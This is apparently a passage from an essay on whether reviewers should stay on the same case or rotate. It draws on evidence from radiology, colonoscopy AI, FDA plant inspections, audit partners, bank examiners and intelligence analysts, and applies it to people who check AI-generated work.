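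Kim and Mansfield assigned causes to nearly 1,300 errors in these cases. As Brady reports, radiologists had overlooked a visible abnormality in 42% of errors, and in 22% they had found one abnormality and stopped looking for others. In 6% they had relied uncritically on an earlier report, and in another 5% they had failed to consult earlier images. The last two figures are shares of all errors, including first misses, and reliance on an earlier report was probably a more common cause among repeated errors.

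*Errors, discrepancies and underlying bias in radiology with case examples* (Onder, Yarasir and colleagues, 2021) describes a case in which an error passed from one report to the next. A man who had had cancer of the larynx came back for regular neck scans, which also showed the tops of his lungs. Each report mentioned scarring there. Inside the scarring on the right, a nodule was slowly growing, which turned out to be a new lung cancer. Because earlier reports had already attributed the area's appearance to scarring, radiologists didn't examine it carefully, and they missed the nodule repeatedly until it was large.

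This can happen even when a different radiologist reads each scan. A new reader opens the last report, reads "scarring", finds scarring where the report says it is and writes that nothing has changed. The next reader then has two reports that agree and may take them for independent opinions, although the second followed the first. If an organisation rotates its reviewers but gives each newcomer the previous reviewer's conclusions, much of the expectation carries over. An AI that drafts the new report from the old one could repeat the error in the same way.

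Brady describes an experiment at Massachusetts General Hospital in which three experienced radiologists reread 60 abdominal scans without seeing the original reports. They had written half of those reports, and colleagues had written the rest. The three radiologists disagreed in a major way with 26% of their colleagues' reports and 32% of their own, so having read a scan before evidently didn't commit them to their earlier conclusions. They reread each scan only once, so we can't infer what a reviewer remembers about a patient she sees every year. But the result suggests that the written report can do more than the reader's memory to preserve an old conclusion.

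### What earlier images add

An earlier image is also part of the record, but unlike a report it doesn't include an earlier reader's conclusion. In *The Impact of Prior Mammograms on the Diagnostic Performance of Radiologists* (Trieu, Borecky and colleagues, 2023), 612 Australian radiologists read test sets drawn from 540 mammograms. Some of the mammograms came with the woman's previous one, taken about two years earlier on a machine from the same manufacturer or a different one. The rest were from women at their first screening.

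| | No earlier image | Earlier image, different manufacturer | Earlier image, same manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected | 80.3% | 78.5% | 71.2% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 74.9% | 77.1% | 78.7% |

Radiologists detected the smallest share of cancers and raised the fewest false alarms when they had an earlier image from the same make of machine. On these averages, d′, which measures the ability to tell cancer from healthy tissue, is about 1.4 for that group and 1.5 for the other two. The lower detection rate therefore mostly reflects a greater reluctance to flag, and only slightly a poorer ability to identify cancer.

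Hiding earlier images because of this result would be a mistake. The three groups consisted of different women, and nobody read the same mammogram both with and without its predecessor. Each group had only 47 to 69 cancers, and having 612 readers doesn't correct for a group that happens to contain harder ones. Size doesn't seem to explain the gap, since just over half the cancers in each group were no larger than ten millimetres. If earlier images in themselves made readers miss cancers, those from a different manufacturer should have done so too. Trieu and colleagues suggest that a different machine shows the breast slightly differently and so gives the reader extra information. That is possible, but easier cancers in that group would produce the same result.

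Older research that Trieu and colleagues cite is better designed on this point. Three radiologists read the same 150 film mammograms with and without earlier ones. With the earlier images, all three cleared more of the healthy women, while the share of cancers they found went from 40.3% to 37.7%. In the records of more than 48,000 mammograms, the recall rate was 3.8% when radiologists compared them with earlier films and 4.9% when they did not, with no significant difference in the number of cancers detected. Earlier images seem to help mainly with dismissing suspicious-looking features that have been there for years.

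A longer record may also help radiologists find cancers. Trieu and colleagues mention one study in which radiologists who compared a mammogram with two or more earlier ones found 2.3 more cancers per 1,000 examinations than those who used only one earlier mammogram, and recalled fewer women. Comparing images across four years may reveal a change too slow to see between two consecutive ones.

Trieu and colleagues recommend looking at the current images and forming an impression before opening the earlier ones. A reviewer of AI-written code could likewise form an impression of the current version before reading the comments on the previous one. Any qualified reader can follow this procedure, so a good archive can still be useful after the person who built it leaves.

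### Following up one's own decisions

Having the same reviewer return should matter more for feedback, because the person who made the original decision learns the most from its result. In breast screening, the radiologist who recalls a woman for further tests does not always carry them out. Buist, Anderson and Smith (2014), in *Effect of Radiologists’ Diagnostic Work-up Volume on Interpretive Performance*, used this to test whether feedback helps. They linked 651,671 mammograms read by 96 radiologists between 2002 and 2006 to cancer registries. They then examined how radiologists' screening performance varied with the number of follow-up examinations they did, both for women they had recalled themselves and for women colleagues had recalled.

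The registries also record cancers in women whom a radiologist had cleared, which makes this a stronger test than the code-review studies. Radiologists who followed up more of their own recalls detected a larger share of cancers, but they also recalled more healthy women. That pattern would be expected if feedback made them readier to recall women, and it doesn't establish that they had become better at telling who had cancer. The causation could also be reversed, since a radiologist who recalls many women has more recalls to follow up, whether or not she learns from them. Follow-ups also don't show her the cancers she missed, because the women she cleared don't come back for tests.

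Feedback can reach people who have moved on if someone sends it to them. In *Social networks and expertise development for Australian breast radiologists*, Tavakoli Taba, Hossain and colleagues (2017) interviewed 17 radiologists about how they learn. The radiologists often read screening mammograms alone in a cubicle and could not immediately tell whether a decision was right. They said they learned a lot from team meetings where a pathologist presented biopsy results and explained what the suspicious area had turned out to be. Attendance was voluntary, and some radiologists didn't have time to go. A company that rotates its AI reviewers could likewise preserve some of the feedback that continuity provides by sending each later complaint to the person who approved the output, wherever she works now.

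### Whether skill survives long use of AI

A reviewer who stays in the same job can still lose skill if an AI takes over part of the work. Researchers can check for this in colonoscopy because doctors who use AI to look for growths in the bowel also do some examinations without it. The usual measure is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Sánchez cites a randomized trial in which using AI raised this share from 40.4% to 54.8%.

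Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors did without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres began using it routinely in late 2021. Sánchez reports that the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the data are compatible with anything from a slight decline to a very large one.

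Nobody knows how many of the patients had adenomas, so a drop in these percentages could mean that the doctors missed more or that there were fewer to find. The patients before and after were different people, and the study ran from September to March, so the season or some other change over those months could have affected who came in. HMP Global Learning Network, a medical news service, reports that the odds of finding an adenoma were 3.6 times as high in patients aged 60 or over as in younger ones. The researchers adjusted for age and sex and still found 31% lower odds after the introduction of AI, but they could not adjust for differences that nobody had recorded.

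Reiss, in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*, reports that chance decided which colonoscopies used the AI once the centres had it. This makes it less likely that doctors saved the AI for patients they were worried about, which would have left healthier people in the examinations without it. The comparison of autumn with winter is still open to other explanations. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

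Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result was a surprise, and suspected that over-reliance on AI was partly to blame. Three months is a very short time for experienced doctors to forget what an adenoma looks like. They may instead have got used to waiting for the AI to mark one and searched less thoroughly, much as the British mammogram readers looked at slightly fewer points when the software had missed a cancer. That habit might fade within weeks of working without AI, whereas lost knowledge would take longer to rebuild. The Polish records stop after three months, so they can't show which happened.

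The decline isn't inevitable either. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on another colonoscopy study, by Okumura and colleagues, calls the study's findings "a reassuring signal". Doctors could plausibly learn from an AI that keeps pointing out growths they missed, provided they look for themselves first.

An organisation whose reviewers get AI help could measure this directly by switching the help off for a random tenth of items, planting errors in some of those items, and comparing the reviewers' hit and false-alarm rates from one quarter to the next. The same reviewers would have to stay for several quarters, because otherwise a change in the rates might only reflect a change of staff.

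## What happens when inspectors, auditors and bank examiners rotate

Inspectors, auditors and bank examiners often have to move on because of a rule or a schedule, whereas code reviewers and radiologists usually return to a file or a patient because a colleague asks them to or the work happens to reach them. When a new inspector takes over a factory, the factory is much the same as it was the month before, so comparing the two inspectors' reports comes closer to testing reviewer continuity itself than any of the evidence so far.

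Agencies rarely assign inspectors at random. They tend to send people who live nearby or know the product, and they visit troubled plants more often, so the same inspectors may return to those plants more often. A new inspector also differs from the old one in ways other than familiarity with the plant. Macher, Mayo and Nickerson, in *Exploring the Information Asymmetry Gap*, examined more than 14,000 inspections of drug factories by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Some investigators were 30% more likely than the median investigator to impose a sanction, and others were 20% less likely. Researchers who ignore such differences could mistake a new inspector's strictness for an ability to notice more problems.

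### Return visits to medical-device plants

*Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) linked FDA inspections of medical device plants to later recalls, in which companies withdraw or correct faulty products. The data covered seven years and included 4,767 inspections and 2,863 recalls at 2,244 plants, according to *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017), a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS.

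They used a hazard model, which estimates how likely a plant is to have a recall at any given moment. Each characteristic of the plant or the inspection multiplies an underlying risk:

risk = baseline risk × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

If β is 0.19 per previous visit by the same investigator, each additional visit multiplies the risk by exp(0.19), or about 1.21. The model also controls for the company, the type of device, the number of products and the plant's recent recalls.

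Overall, inspection results predicted later recalls well. The risk of a recall was about a third lower where the investigator had required no action than where the inspection had led to official action. But this difference shrank as the same investigator kept returning, and the results became unreliable predictors. The recall risk also rose with these repeat visits, whatever the result.

| Visit by the same investigator | Inspections | Share of all inspections | Recall risk compared with first visit |
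|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3,197 | 67% | – |
| Second | 1,285 | 27% | 21% higher |
| Third | 171 | 4% | 57% higher |
| Fourth or later | 114 | 2% | no separate figure |

The second-visit estimate is based on a fair number of inspections, but the third-visit estimate is based on only 171, so the true increase could be much smaller or larger. With so few later visits, the study can't show the effect of keeping an inspector at one plant for ten years.

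INFORMS also reports a projection that rotating investigators would prevent about 100 recalls a year, or 20%, for $800,000 in extra travel costs. The counts suggest that this is optimistic. Suppose that all inspections would lead to equally many recalls if they were first visits, and that every visit from the third onwards carries the 57% increase. Turning all return visits into first visits would then prevent about 8% of recalls:

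(1,285 × 0.21 + 285 × 0.57) / (4,767 + 1,285 × 0.21 + 285 × 0.57) ≈ 0.08

The fall could still reach 20% if recalls cluster at plants the same investigator visits often, and plants with more recent recalls tended to have more return visits. Even if the fall is 8%, rotation would cost only about $24,000 per recall prevented, if the travel figure is annual.

All this assumes that the return visits cause the extra recalls. Checks in the online appendix to *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* make that more plausible. Investigators returned more often to plants whose devices need the FDA's strictest form of approval, but the model allows for this. The result of the previous inspection didn't predict whether the same investigator would come back. The increase in risk was about as large when the researchers allowed for each investigator's usual strictness.

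Returning investigators don't seem to have become lenient either. Their inspections led to official action about as often as those of first-time visitors, although the estimate is imprecise and can't rule out a drop of nearly a fifth in the odds with each visit. But their findings matched later recalls less well. This looks more like a loss of d′, the ability to tell good plants from bad, than a higher threshold for flagging.

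Recall risk also varied with the order of visits. In 73% of return visits, the investigator had also made the previous inspection, and these back-to-back returns were associated with a higher recall risk. When a colleague had inspected the plant in between, the investigator's return was associated with a recall risk about 40% lower. There were only 423 such visits, and the estimate more than doubles in another version of the model, so its size is very uncertain. But an investigator who returns after a colleague's visit probably knows the plant about as well as one who comes straight back, so if knowing the plant were itself the problem, both kinds of return should have raised the risk.

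Consecutive visits by the same investigator could do harm by making her complacent. If she found the storeroom in order last year, she may not open it this year. She might instead protect her past judgments, since a fault she reports now may be one she missed before. Or she might be subject to capture, drifting towards the interests or outlook of those she oversees. Siemsen suggests in the press release that familiarity with a repeat investigator also lets the plant relax its standards. These explanations call for different remedies, but inspection and recall records aren't enough to tell them apart.

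### Attention on a second visit

The clearest evidence of complacency comes from restaurant inspections in Florida. Jin and Lee (2018), in *A Tale of Repetition*, found that a new inspector reported 13% to 18% more violations than the previous inspector had on a second visit, after allowing for how strict each inspector was. They think inspectors probably pay more attention the first time. Capture is less likely, because two visits give an inspector little time to befriend the owner.

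*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at almost 6,000 suppliers to international companies. Audit teams reported fewer violations when one of their members had audited the factory before, and also when they had less experience or training. Domain experience and case familiarity therefore had opposite effects, which a study comparing "experienced" with "inexperienced" auditors could have missed.

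The researchers attribute this to people concentrating on information that fits the tacit knowledge they already have. A returning auditor tends to recheck the problems she highlighted last time and overlook new ones. But she can use general auditing skill at any factory. Managers told the researchers that experienced auditors learn, for example, how to detect that a factory employs children even when none are there on the day of the audit.

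Neither study establishes how many real violations the returning inspectors missed, because factories may have fixed problems between visits and newcomers may report trivial ones. Short and colleagues cite research in which new government inspectors reported every violation because they lacked the confidence to judge which ones were dangerous. The device-plant study is useful here because a recall doesn't depend directly on what the investigator wrote down.

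If complacency is the main problem, a manager could replace the reviewer or send the same one to parts of the system she didn't examine last time. Sending the same reviewer would do little if she has already seen a fault and is reluctant to report it.

### Why an expected successor brings out bad news

Loan officers at a large multinational bank in Argentina recommended how much to lend to each business borrower and rated every month how likely the firm was to repay, from 1 for the safest to 5. The bank recommended that no officer stay with a borrower for more than three years, so the chance that a borrower would get a new officer rose sharply at the end of the third year. Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008), in *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, compared the officers' ratings with those that other banks gave the same firms.

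During the first two years, the officers' ratings became more optimistic than the other banks' and worse at predicting which firms would default. By the end of the second year, firms rated 2 were no more likely to default than those rated 1, after allowing for the other banks' ratings. The optimism disappeared in the third year, and by the end of that year the difference in default probability between the two groups was 28 percentage points.

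Complacency or a settled mind-set doesn't easily explain this, because neither should disappear just as the officer is due to leave. She seems to have known about the trouble, or been able to find out, and kept quiet. Ratings that a computer calculated from the same firms' accounts and repayment history showed no such pattern. The officers' ratings also improved when the bank didn't reassign the borrower in the third year after all, so expecting a successor was enough to improve them.

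The effects on officers' careers explain why. Suppose an officer begins to doubt a borrower in month 20. If she downgrades the firm, her manager may ask why she recommended the loan. Officers who downgraded a firm in the third year went on to manage 15% fewer firms. If she waits, the firm may recover and nobody will ask. By month 34, however, she expects a colleague to take over soon. He didn't recommend the loan, so he can report bad news without harming his own career. If he exposes the problem, her career will suffer two to four times as much as if she had reported it herself, so her best choice is now to report it before he takes over.

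The pattern was stronger among officers who had originated more lending and so had more to defend. It was absent in the oldest quarter of officers, presumably because they had established reputations. The newcomers' ratings predicted default as well as those of the officers they replaced, so the newcomers don't seem to have invented bad news to look clever.

This complicates the use of d′ to diagnose what is wrong with a long-serving reviewer. Officers withheld bad news about weak firms, so their ratings became worse at separating good firms from bad. Anyone who saw only the second-year ratings might have concluded that familiarity had dulled the officers' judgment and sent them for training. The device-plant investigators' findings could also have become less informative because they withheld bad news, but their records don't show whether this happened or their judgment got worse.

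A person who checks an AI's output has less to defend than an officer who recommended a loan, but she still has her earlier approvals to defend. Her manager might get some of the benefit of rotation by announcing that a colleague will recheck a random sample of those approvals next month. This would work only if she is better off admitting an oversight than having a colleague find it. A serious drawback of the bank's system was that bad news could go unreported for two years, until the next handover.

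The rotation of audit partners, who lead the teams that check companies' accounts, provides a similar test. Opponents argue that a new partner lacks knowledge of the client, while supporters expect a fresh perspective and a check on the predecessor's work. In *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?*, Lennox, Wu and Zhang studied audit adjustments in China, which are corrections that auditors require before a company publishes its accounts. They found higher-quality audits in the years immediately before and after a mandatory change of partner. A newcomer's fresh perspective can't explain the improvement before the change, so the outgoing partner may be correcting problems before a successor takes over, much as the loan officers did.

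The benefit of rotation seems to depend on what other checks exist. Bandyopadhyay, Chen and Yu (2014), in *Mandatory audit partner rotation, audit market concentration, and audit quality*, studied 273 listed Chinese companies and found better audits in the three years after a rotation. The improvement was greatest in provinces with weaker legal institutions and many competing audit firms. They found no improvement where legal institutions were more developed or a few large firms dominated the market. Rotation may add little where auditors already have good reason to fear a lawsuit.

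US law requires the lead audit partner to change at least every five years (Lennox, 2014, *Auditor tenure and rotation*). In 2003 the audit agency of the US Congress, now the Government Accountability Office (GAO), doubted that forcing companies to change audit firms was the most efficient remedy. A new partner in the same firm can still use its files and ask the junior staff what happened last year, while a new firm starts with much less information.

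### Capture in bank supervision

GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2020) explains that a bank can capture an examiner by holding out the prospect of a job. Executives can also make disagreement uncomfortable and cooperation rewarding, until an examiner softens her findings to avoid another unpleasant meeting. The same risk could arise with outside evaluators who work inside an AI company, whom Anthropic has compared to resident bank examiners.

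Capture can affect a whole agency as well as one examiner. State and federal supervisors take turns examining state-chartered US banks, on fixed schedules of 12 or 18 months that the banks don't choose. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2012) found that federal supervisors downgraded the same banks about twice as often as state supervisors did. More banks failed in states whose supervisors were more lenient than their federal counterparts, which suggests that the federal supervisors' stricter ratings were at least partly justified.

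This study compares institutions, so it doesn't show whether an examiner who knows a bank well is better or worse than a new one. The researchers found suggestive evidence that money was part of the reason for the gap in downgrades. Banks pay examination fees to state supervisors but not to federal ones, and the gap was wider for larger banks, which pay more. If a state agency is lenient with banks because it needs their fees, rotating its examiners won't help much. An AI company that pays for its own monitoring could create the same problem, however often the monitors change.

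Banks also reported more bad loans and held more capital under federal supervision, and some of these changes began as the federal examination approached. A predictable schedule therefore gave them time to make changes before the examiners arrived. But the loan officers became more candid because they knew in advance that someone would take over from them. An organisation that rotates its reviewers may do best to tell them well in advance when someone will take over, without telling the people whose work they check.

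The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures US bank deposits and supervises about 3,300 banks, rotates the examiners who lead its inspections. According to GAO, the lead examiner at a large bank serves for five years and must then stay away from that bank for at least two. At a small bank, nobody may lead more than two examinations in a row.

The FDIC doesn't rotate the case managers who review examiners' reports and can change the ratings examiners propose. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024), which followed the failures of Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, recommended that the FDIC consider rotating case managers at large banks. Some examiners had complained that managers changed their conclusions without consulting them. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, another federal bank supervisor, rotate comparable staff every five years,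 according to American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'*.

The FDIC disagreed, arguing that case managers are themselves a defence against captured examiners and inconsistent examinations. GAO replied that case managers could be captured too. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), a letter to the FDIC's chairman dated June 8, listed the recommendation as still open. GAO based its argument on interviews, documents and general principles of independence. It didn't compare how many problems rotated and unrotated case managers missed, so its case for rotation is reasonable but untested.

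Besides rotation, GAO's remedies include having several people with different ties to the bank review important decisions, recording disagreements, and restricting examiners' moves to banks they have supervised. If an examiner joins a bank she examined in the previous 18 months, the FDIC is supposed to review her working papers.

These measures depend on accurate and complete records. GAO reviewed eight small-bank examinations and found two whose reports left out high-risk areas that were in the original plan, although, according to the files, the examiners had followed the plan. A successor who relied on the files would have missed the omissions unless she compared the report with the plan.

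### What a change of examiner costs

Examiners disagree, so rotation makes a bank's rating depend partly on who examines it. *Noisy Experts?* (Agarwal, Morais and colleagues, 2024) studied US banks whose examiners rotate in a way that appears unrelated to the banks' condition. Supervisors rate banks from 1 for the safest to 5, and a 3 brings much closer oversight. The study estimated that, because of who examined it, a healthy bank that deserved a 2 had a 4.2% chance at each examination of getting a 3 or worse, and a 5.0% chance of getting a 1 and less scrutiny than it should have had.

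Keeping the same examiner would hide this disagreement without resolving it. A bank with a lenient examiner would get lenient ratings every year, and nobody would have a second opinion to compare them with. But frequent changes also cause problems. Where ratings were hard to predict, banks appear to have protected themselves by holding more capital and lending less. This lends some support to the FDIC's point about consistency, since a case manager who stays can notice when a new examiner is much stricter than the last. A team that rotates its AI reviewers could occasionally have them all check the same batch of planted errors, to help it tell whether a change in results comes from the reviewer or the AI.

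Examiners' ratings predicted trouble better than a simple algorithm that used only measurable facts about the bank, so the researchers don't conclude that examiners should simply follow a formula. To check that the ratings weren't just causing the later outcomes, they looked at loans the bank had made before the examination. The part of the rating that the measurable facts couldn't explain still helped predict how those loans would perform. Examiners had apparently learned something from talking to managers and reading documents.

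Economists use the term "soft information" for knowledge that is hard to put into numbers, such as whether a bank's managers can be trusted. In *Bank Supervision as Information Production*, Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026) examined how access to soft information affects ratings, using 25,245 examinations of 2,593 US bank holding companies. They predicted each rating from the bank's previous rating and its financial and market data, which explained 70% to 80% of the variation. The examiners' actual ratings differed from the predictions by 0.219 of a grade on average.

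Examiners departed 0.027 of a grade further when they worked on site, and 0.033 of a grade less when their office was at least 50 miles from the bank. Being on site made little difference for publicly traded banks, where investors and analysts already reveal a lot. These results fit the idea that examiners who get close to a bank learn things that its published accounts don't contain. Distance still mattered when a bank changed examiners, so differences between nearby and distant banks don't fully explain the result.

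A rating that departs further from the prediction isn't necessarily more accurate, though. An examiner who has become friendly with a nearby bank's managers would also depart from the prediction. Beyhaghi and colleagues show that banks shrank and built up capital after unexpectedly tough ratings, but banks may react to a tough rating whether or not they deserved it. Bad loans rose slightly after unexpectedly lenient ratings, so some of that leniency may have been a mistake. The evidence from loans made before the examination is a better reason to think that soft information improves ratings.

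Both studies support letting examiners get close to a bank, but that doesn't require letting them stay for years. A new examiner can work on site, interview the managers and live nearby, but she can't remember how the managers explained a similar problem three years ago. Neither study measured how much such memories help, so the best argument against rotation remains largely untested.

Rotation can't help much when all examiners change their standards together. On average, ratings were 0.28 of a grade more lenient than the model predicted during the 2007–2009 financial crisis, and 0.08 stricter in 2014, after new legislation. Part of this difference may come from using one model for very different years. But if all examiners were too lenient, a successor from the same agency would probably have been too lenient as well.

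The FDIC's rule for large banks allows a lead examiner to return after two years, which keeps some of her knowledge available while a colleague takes over. The best evidence here for this arrangement is that recall risk was lower at device plants where an investigator returned after a colleague's visit, although that finding comes from only a few hundred inspections.

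## Intelligence analysis: scored forecasts, fieldwork and inquiries

Intelligence agencies must decide how long to keep an analyst on one country, as bank supervisors must with examiners and banks. An analyst who has followed Iran for twenty years speaks the language and remembers how the government behaved in earlier crises, but she may be the last to believe that it is about to fall. The evidence on whether to keep her there looks contradictory. Researchers who scored more than a thousand forecasts found that senior analysts did somewhat better than junior ones. But people who look back at famous surprises often conclude that the most experienced analysts were the most surprised.

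### Scoring 15 Canadian analysts

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts by 15 analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa for the Canadian government between 2005 and 2011. In internal versions of their reports, the analysts gave each forecast a probability, such as a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch a war in the next six months. Two experts from outside the analysts' division later checked whether the forecast events had happened. They couldn't give a clear answer for about a fifth of the forecasts, usually because the wording was too vague, and the main results exclude those.

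The scores separate discrimination from calibration. Discrimination means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. Calibration means that events given a 75% chance happen about 75% of the time. A forecaster who knows that 40% of events of a certain kind usually happen, and gives each one a 40% chance, is well calibrated but has no discrimination.

Both affect the Brier score, (f − o)², where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Mandel and Barnes grouped the forecasts by their stated probability and split the average score into three parts:

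average Brier score = uncertainty − discrimination + calibration error

0.074 = 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016

Uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the share of events that happened overall. Discrimination is the average squared difference between p and the share that happened in each group. Calibration error is the average squared difference between each group's share and the probability the analysts had stated.

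The forecasts therefore explained 0.182/0.240, or 76%, of the variation in outcomes. The calibration error means that stated probabilities typically differed from observed frequencies by about 13 percentage points, mainly because the analysts were underconfident. Events they called likely happened even more often than they had said. Mandel and Barnes could remove much of this error afterwards by moving forecasts to more extreme points on the same scale, for instance from 75% to 90%. A manager could do the same for any group with a stable bias in confidence, but it wouldn't make anyone better at telling which events will happen.

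Mandel and Barnes compared senior and junior analysts by the area under a curve that plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. The area equals the chance that analysts had given a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to one that didn't. Guessing gives 0.5. The senior analysts scored 0.951 and the junior analysts 0.909, so the seniors ranked about 5% of such pairs wrongly and the juniors about 9%. On the usual bell-curve assumptions, these areas correspond to d′ values of about 2.3 and 1.9.

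That is a modest advantage, and with only seven senior analysts, one or two outstanding people could have produced it. The comparison also doesn't adjust for difficulty, which mattered slightly more than seniority did (0.966 for easier forecasts and 0.913 for harder ones). The senior analysts' true advantage is larger if they took the harder questions and smaller if they took the easier ones. Managers reviewed the forecasts and other experts were often consulted, so the scores partly reflect their judgment.

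Seniority is also a poor measure of how long an analyst has covered one country. Barnes generally classified analysts as senior after more than four years in the unit, and sometimes sooner if they had worked in a similar unit or spent a long time in the region. An analyst with five years in the unit could have covered three countries. The result is therefore evidence for the value of domain experience, possibly mixed with some case familiarity. It doesn't show whether managers should keep analysts on the same country.

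Earlier research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock had found that experience made no difference to political experts' forecasts, and that even the best of them explained only about 20% of the variation in outcomes. Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, warned against comparing the two sets of results. Many of the earlier forecasts looked five years or more ahead, while 96% of the Canadian ones covered less than a year. More than half of the Canadian forecasts had Brier scores of 0 or 0.01, which suggests that many of the questions were easy. The experts who rated the questions' difficulty did so afterwards, when they could already have known the answers. These objections are serious for any ranking of Canadian analysts against other forecasters, but they matter less when comparing senior and junior analysts, who worked in the same unit on the same region.

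Most intelligence organisations don't score their forecasts this way. Doing so is evidently practical, since *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (2021) reports on a long-term Canadian study.

### Habits that went with accurate forecasts

IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran a much larger test, a public forecasting tournament. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), Mellers, Stone and colleagues examined 743 participants who made more than 150,000 forecasts on 199 questions over two years. One question asked whether North Korea would test a nuclear device between January and April 2012. The participants were not professional analysts. The researchers had recruited them through professional societies, alumni associations and science blogs, and nearly two thirds had some postgraduate training.

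| | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Updating forecasts often | 0.49 |
| Spending longer on a question before forecasting | 0.30 |
| Working in a team | 0.30 |
| Intelligence, from several tests | 0.22 |
| Political knowledge | 0.22 |
| Training in probability | 0.17 |
| Open-minded thinking | 0.10 |

The researchers assigned people to teams and training at random, so teams and training probably did improve accuracy. The other figures are only correlations. People who answered more questions weren't more accurate, which is a reason not to equate a large volume of work with skill.

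Frequent updating had the strongest link to accuracy, although the average participant made only about 1.6 forecasts per question. The link disappeared when the researchers scored only people's first forecasts. Frequent updaters therefore seem to have done well because they returned to questions when the news changed, not because their first forecasts were better. A reviewer of AI-written analysis could do the same if she stayed responsible for a report after approving it. The average question was open for 109 days, so she would need to stay for months rather than years.

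Forecasting skill also seemed to carry over between subjects. People who did well on one region tended to do well on others, and the 100 best forecasters on the first 25 questions stayed well ahead of the 100 worst for the rest of the tournament. Participants saw their scores whenever a question closed, which gave them the feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for learning. Scores on a test of abstract reasoning predicted accuracy less well in the last 50 questions than in the first 50, as one would expect if practice had partly made up for differences in ability.

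This does not settle whether a specialist should keep working on the same country. Mellers and colleagues did not measure how long anyone had studied a particular place. The questions also covered the whole world, so someone who had spent ten years studying Syria would probably have had few chances to use that knowledge.

### The paradox of expertise

Rob Johnston, an anthropologist, began studying US intelligence analysts four days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He conducted 489 interviews, ran focus groups, and watched and joined analysts at work. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence published his findings as *Analytic Culture in the US Intelligence Community* (2005). Johnston counted at least 160 methods of analysis in use but found no research across the agencies showing which worked best for which problem. Gregory Treverton writes in the foreword that analysts most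 often brainstormed briefly from earlier analysis, which biased them towards confirming it, much as the previous report led radiologists to keep finding "scarring".

Johnston's best-known argument, the paradox of expertise, rests mainly on other people's experiments, not on these interviews. Experts learn by storing many cases. A chess master knows about 50,000 patterns, and a radiologist finishing four years of specialist training has seen about 48,000 cases. This helps them recognize what matters, solve problems faster and notice their own mistakes. But in more than 200 experiments over 70 years, experts generally predicted no better than simple statistical models with the same information.

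Johnston attributes this to the narrow focus that makes people experts, and in *Reducing Analytic Error* gives the example of an economist who sees that a country is spending more on technology, chemicals and research. She may fit the figures into a familiar spending pattern, record them as a new one or dismiss them as an anomaly. A chemist might see the beginnings of a weapons program, but the economist will consult one only if she suspects that economic data could mean something outside economics.

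This is a good reason to have people from different fields look at the same material, but it isn't an argument for rotation. The experiments compared experts with statistical models. They did not compare people who had ten years on a subject with newcomers, who might have done even worse against the models.

One of Johnston's own examples favors case familiarity. A judge has gone to the theater every Friday for ten years, so a statistical model predicts that she will go this Friday. Someone who knows she broke her leg on Thursday will make a better prediction. Johnston notes that a single fact rarely decides a real forecast. Still, a long-serving reviewer may know many facts of this kind that the AI and a new colleague lack, such as that a customer changed its accounting software last week.

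### Why the specialists missed the war

Jack Davis, who spent half a century at the CIA as an analyst, manager and teacher, thought experts were most vulnerable when conditions changed. In an essay that Bruce (2016) reprinted in *In Further Remembrance of Jack Davis*, he explained that an expert's mind-set, in Heuer's sense of settled expectations, usually works well because most countries go on behaving as they did before. He compared analysis by mind-set to nuclear power stations, which are excellent for production between meltdowns. When something unprecedented begins, experts have "more to unlearn" than other people.

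The Arab–Israeli war of October 1973 is his fullest example. CIA analysts knew that Egypt and Syria were mobilizing, but took the movements for exercises or preparation against an Israeli attack. They believed that Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, wouldn't start a war he would lose, and that he needed several more years to rebuild his air force. Sadat planned to use Soviet anti-aircraft missiles instead, and his government encouraged the belief about the air force. On 6 October the CIA told Secretary of State Henry Kissinger that war was unlikely, hours after he had learned from other sources that it had begun.

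A supervisor later told Davis how successive warnings had failed to change his team's judgment. The team had decided not to panic until they saw a certain sign. When it appeared, they waited for another and then a third, and by then the war was under way. Davis suggests that managers ask analysts what new evidence would change their key assumptions. The supervisor's team had answers but kept replacing them, so it would probably help if analysts wrote their answers down and gave them to a colleague.

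At least two less specialized officials were more worried than the experts. The chairman of the committee responsible for warnings was ready to raise the alarm two weeks in a row. Each time he called in the CIA's Middle East specialists and deferred to them, because he covered the whole world and had only recently begun reading closely about the region. His concern as a fresh reviewer therefore made no difference. An organisation that pairs a newcomer with a veteran needs a way to keep the newcomer's objection from being dropped just because the veteran is confident.

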